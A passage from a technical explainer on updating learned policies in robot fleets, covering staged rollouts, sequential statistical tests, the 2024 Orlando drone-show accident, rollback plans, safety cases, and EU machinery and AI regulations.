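If 1% of the teams receive the new policy, completing 3,000 missions at 100 a day takes a month. With 10% of the teams, it takes three days. Those 3,000 missions expose people and robots to the same expected number of failures, but the smaller release gives the operator more time to react. If the policy fails in 1% of missions, releasing it to 1% of the teams produces about one failure a day, while a full release would produce about 100 on the first day.

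Updating whole teams together also avoids mixed fleets, in which robots running different versions can interfere with each other even if each version is sound on its own. This may not be possible for carts that share a floor, in which case the mixtures need their own tests. A small rollout stage can't reveal problems that appear only once most of the fleet has changed, such as too many robots asking the same people for help.

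The operator will want to check the results every day, but ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checks. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, applied separately to each day's results, gives at least one false alarm in 64% of 20-day rollouts. The opposite mistake is to restart the count after every failure and wait for 3,000 clean missions in a row, because even a bad policy will eventually produce such a run.

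A sequential test keeps its error rate however often the operator looks. Collisions are too rare to give an early warning, so suppose the operator counts missions with an emergency stop. Under the old policy these made up 1% of missions, and the operator wants to notice if the share rises to 2%. The test keeps a score that starts at 1:

- After a mission with an emergency stop, multiply the score by 2%/1% = 2.
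- After a mission without one, multiply it by 98%/99% ≈ 0.99.

If the share is still 1%, the score stays the same on average, because 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. A positive score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check the score after every mission and roll back the update if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a policy that is no worse than the old one.

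| Missions so far | Missions with a stop expected at the old rate | Number that raises the score to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6 |
| 300 | 3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 48 |

If the share has doubled, the score reaches 20 after about 800 missions on average. The operator can use a second score, with the two rates swapped, to decide when to extend the release. If the share is still 1%, the second score reaches 20 after a little under 1,000 missions on average. Both scores assume that the old rate comes from comparable traffic. Neither counts failures without an emergency stop, such as a deadlock.

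### When the wrong data reach the fleet

Even a well-tested system can cause an accident if its robots start with incomplete or wrong data. On 21 December 2024, a light show with 500 drones began over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The drones followed flight paths from a file rather than a learned policy.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew had not sent the launch file with the final flight paths before a drone show. The show's position was also rotated by 7°, which brought the virtual fence around the drones too close to the audience. The fence setting was 5 m instead of the company's standard 1 m. Drones collided and fell, and one hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The preliminary report gives no probable cause. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, later suspended a remote pilot's licence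 for multiple safety violations at the show.

Shortly before take-off, the crew had restarted the fleet and removed two faulty drones. All the others showed a green status, although the launch file was missing. A pre-mission check therefore needs to compare what each robot has loaded, including the policy version, map, filter settings and limits, with what the release should contain. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, makes this quick.

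Checksums can't detect an error that is already in the release. A map rotated by 7° would pass on every robot, although it would misplace a point 100 m from the centre of rotation by about 12 m. Sending one robot to a known landmark first would reveal the mistake.

### Deciding when to go back

After the collisions in Orlando, the pilot let the show continue because he judged this safer than pausing it and recovering the drones in the air. The remaining drones landed without further incident. Changing a fleet's policy mid-mission can also be more dangerous than finishing the mission under the current one. A rollback plan should therefore cover robots already on a mission. They might finish under closer supervision or stop under their backup controller, while new missions start with the old policy.

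The operator should set the triggers before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. A trigger could be a single violation of the separation limit, a score of 20 in the sequential test, or too many robots standing still.

Rolling back to the old policy requires restoring its monitor, filter settings and margins. If the operator has moved shelves or increased loads since the update, the evidence for the old policy may be out of date. A rollback can also create a mixed fleet, because robots without a radio connection keep the new policy until they reconnect. Rehearsing a rollback with a few robot teams would show how long it takes, but not whether it works when the whole network is overloaded.

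### Which parts of the safety case reopen

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. After an update, engineers can use it to find the claims that relied on the old policy.

*AEROS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a process for building such a case for robot swarms, using the cloakroom as its example. The process, AERoS, adapts guidance for machine learning to emergent behaviour. The paper leaves robots that learn to future work and doesn't say what must be checked again after a policy update. The last column of this table is therefore an inference from what each artefact (a document or result) contains.

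| Stage | Main artefacts | After a policy update |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | System safety requirements, environment and system descriptions [A–E] | Keep, unless speed, sensors, group size or surroundings change |
| Safety requirements | Limits for the swarm [H] | Keep, but check any limit based on the old policy's behaviour |
| Data | Test environments [N], metrics [O, P], log of assumptions [Q] | Keep the metrics; reopen the environments and assumptions |
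| Behaviour | Candidate behaviour [U], development log [V], tested algorithm [W], test results [Y] | Replace |
| Verification | Results [AA] and their log [BB] | Repeat |
| Deployment | Expected errors [EE], operational scenarios [FF], results on the real system [GG] | Reopen the errors and scenarios; repeat the tests |

Each stage also produces part of the written safety argument. Engineers have to revise that part whenever its evidence changes, even if the requirement stays the same. For example, if fewer than five robots are allowed to ask a trained person for help at once, a new policy that makes robots ask more often could break this limit, as in the robotaxi example.

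Some requirements would be hard to check after every update, such as one that allows fewer than one collision above 0.5 m/s in a day of operation without faults. A single day without such a collision is weak evidence, because a swarm that averages three a day still has a 5% chance of having none. It takes three such days to show with 95% confidence that the average is at most one a day.

Another requirement limits the increase in these collisions to less than 0.1% when a tenth of the swarm loses communication. Measuring the rate that precisely requires about a million collisions, which would take 2,700 years at one a day. Only a fast simulator could produce that many, and its errors would probably exceed 0.1%. Abeywickrama and colleagues checked all but one of their safety requirements in simulation, but they leave a worked example of the whole process to future work.

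### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply to warehouse robots and other machines from 20 January 2027. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), the regulation covers machine learning in safety functions, including components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must always assess such components and the machines that contain them. The machine must also stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves.

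Whether the rule applies depends largely on which part of the robot ensures safety. It may not cover a learned policy behind a conventional filter, but it probably covers a learned filter that keeps adapting. It is less clear whether a network counts as self-evolving if engineers retrain it offline and then freeze it. Gowling WLG reads the rule as covering any machine learning used for a safety function.

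The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, also imposes a manufacturer's duties on anyone who makes a "substantial modification". A digital change can count, but only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates or increases a risk that requires additional protection. A retrained policy that the manufacturer had planned for would therefore not normally count.

The EU's AI Act addresses learning systems more explicitly. As adopted in 2024, it requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. A provider might argue that updates within a certified parameter region meet this condition, although the Act doesn't mention such regions.

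However, this rule does not directly cover most robots. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, leaves AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Aircraft and road vehicles already had a similar arrangement. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to the official text from the Council of the EU (2026), laws of this kind are expected to adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. The rule on substantial modification is in Article 43, so those requirements may not include it.

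Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because the AI Act's strict requirements no longer apply to AI that protects workers. The immediate loss is smaller than this suggests, because the amendment also postponed the Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, and EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime. The long-term effect depends on what the Commission adds.

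The duties for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as safety components in road traffic management, begin on 2 December 2027. Systems of a type already on the market before then can remain exempt while their design stays the same, but a significant design change ends the exemption. The recital that explains this exemption doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

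### What technical standards add

ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully, uses a monitor and a simpler recovery function, as the Simplex architecture does. Its 2021 edition provides a way to bound an updated policy's behaviour, but engineers must still check that the monitor and recovery function suit the situations the new policy creates.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main standard for industrial robots. Its two parts cover the robot itself and the application or cell in which it works. In 2023, Abeywickrama and colleagues noted that ISO 10218 and related standards dealt with individual robots and did not cover safety problems that emerge in a swarm. So even if each robot meets the standard, an operator can't conclude that the updated group is safe.
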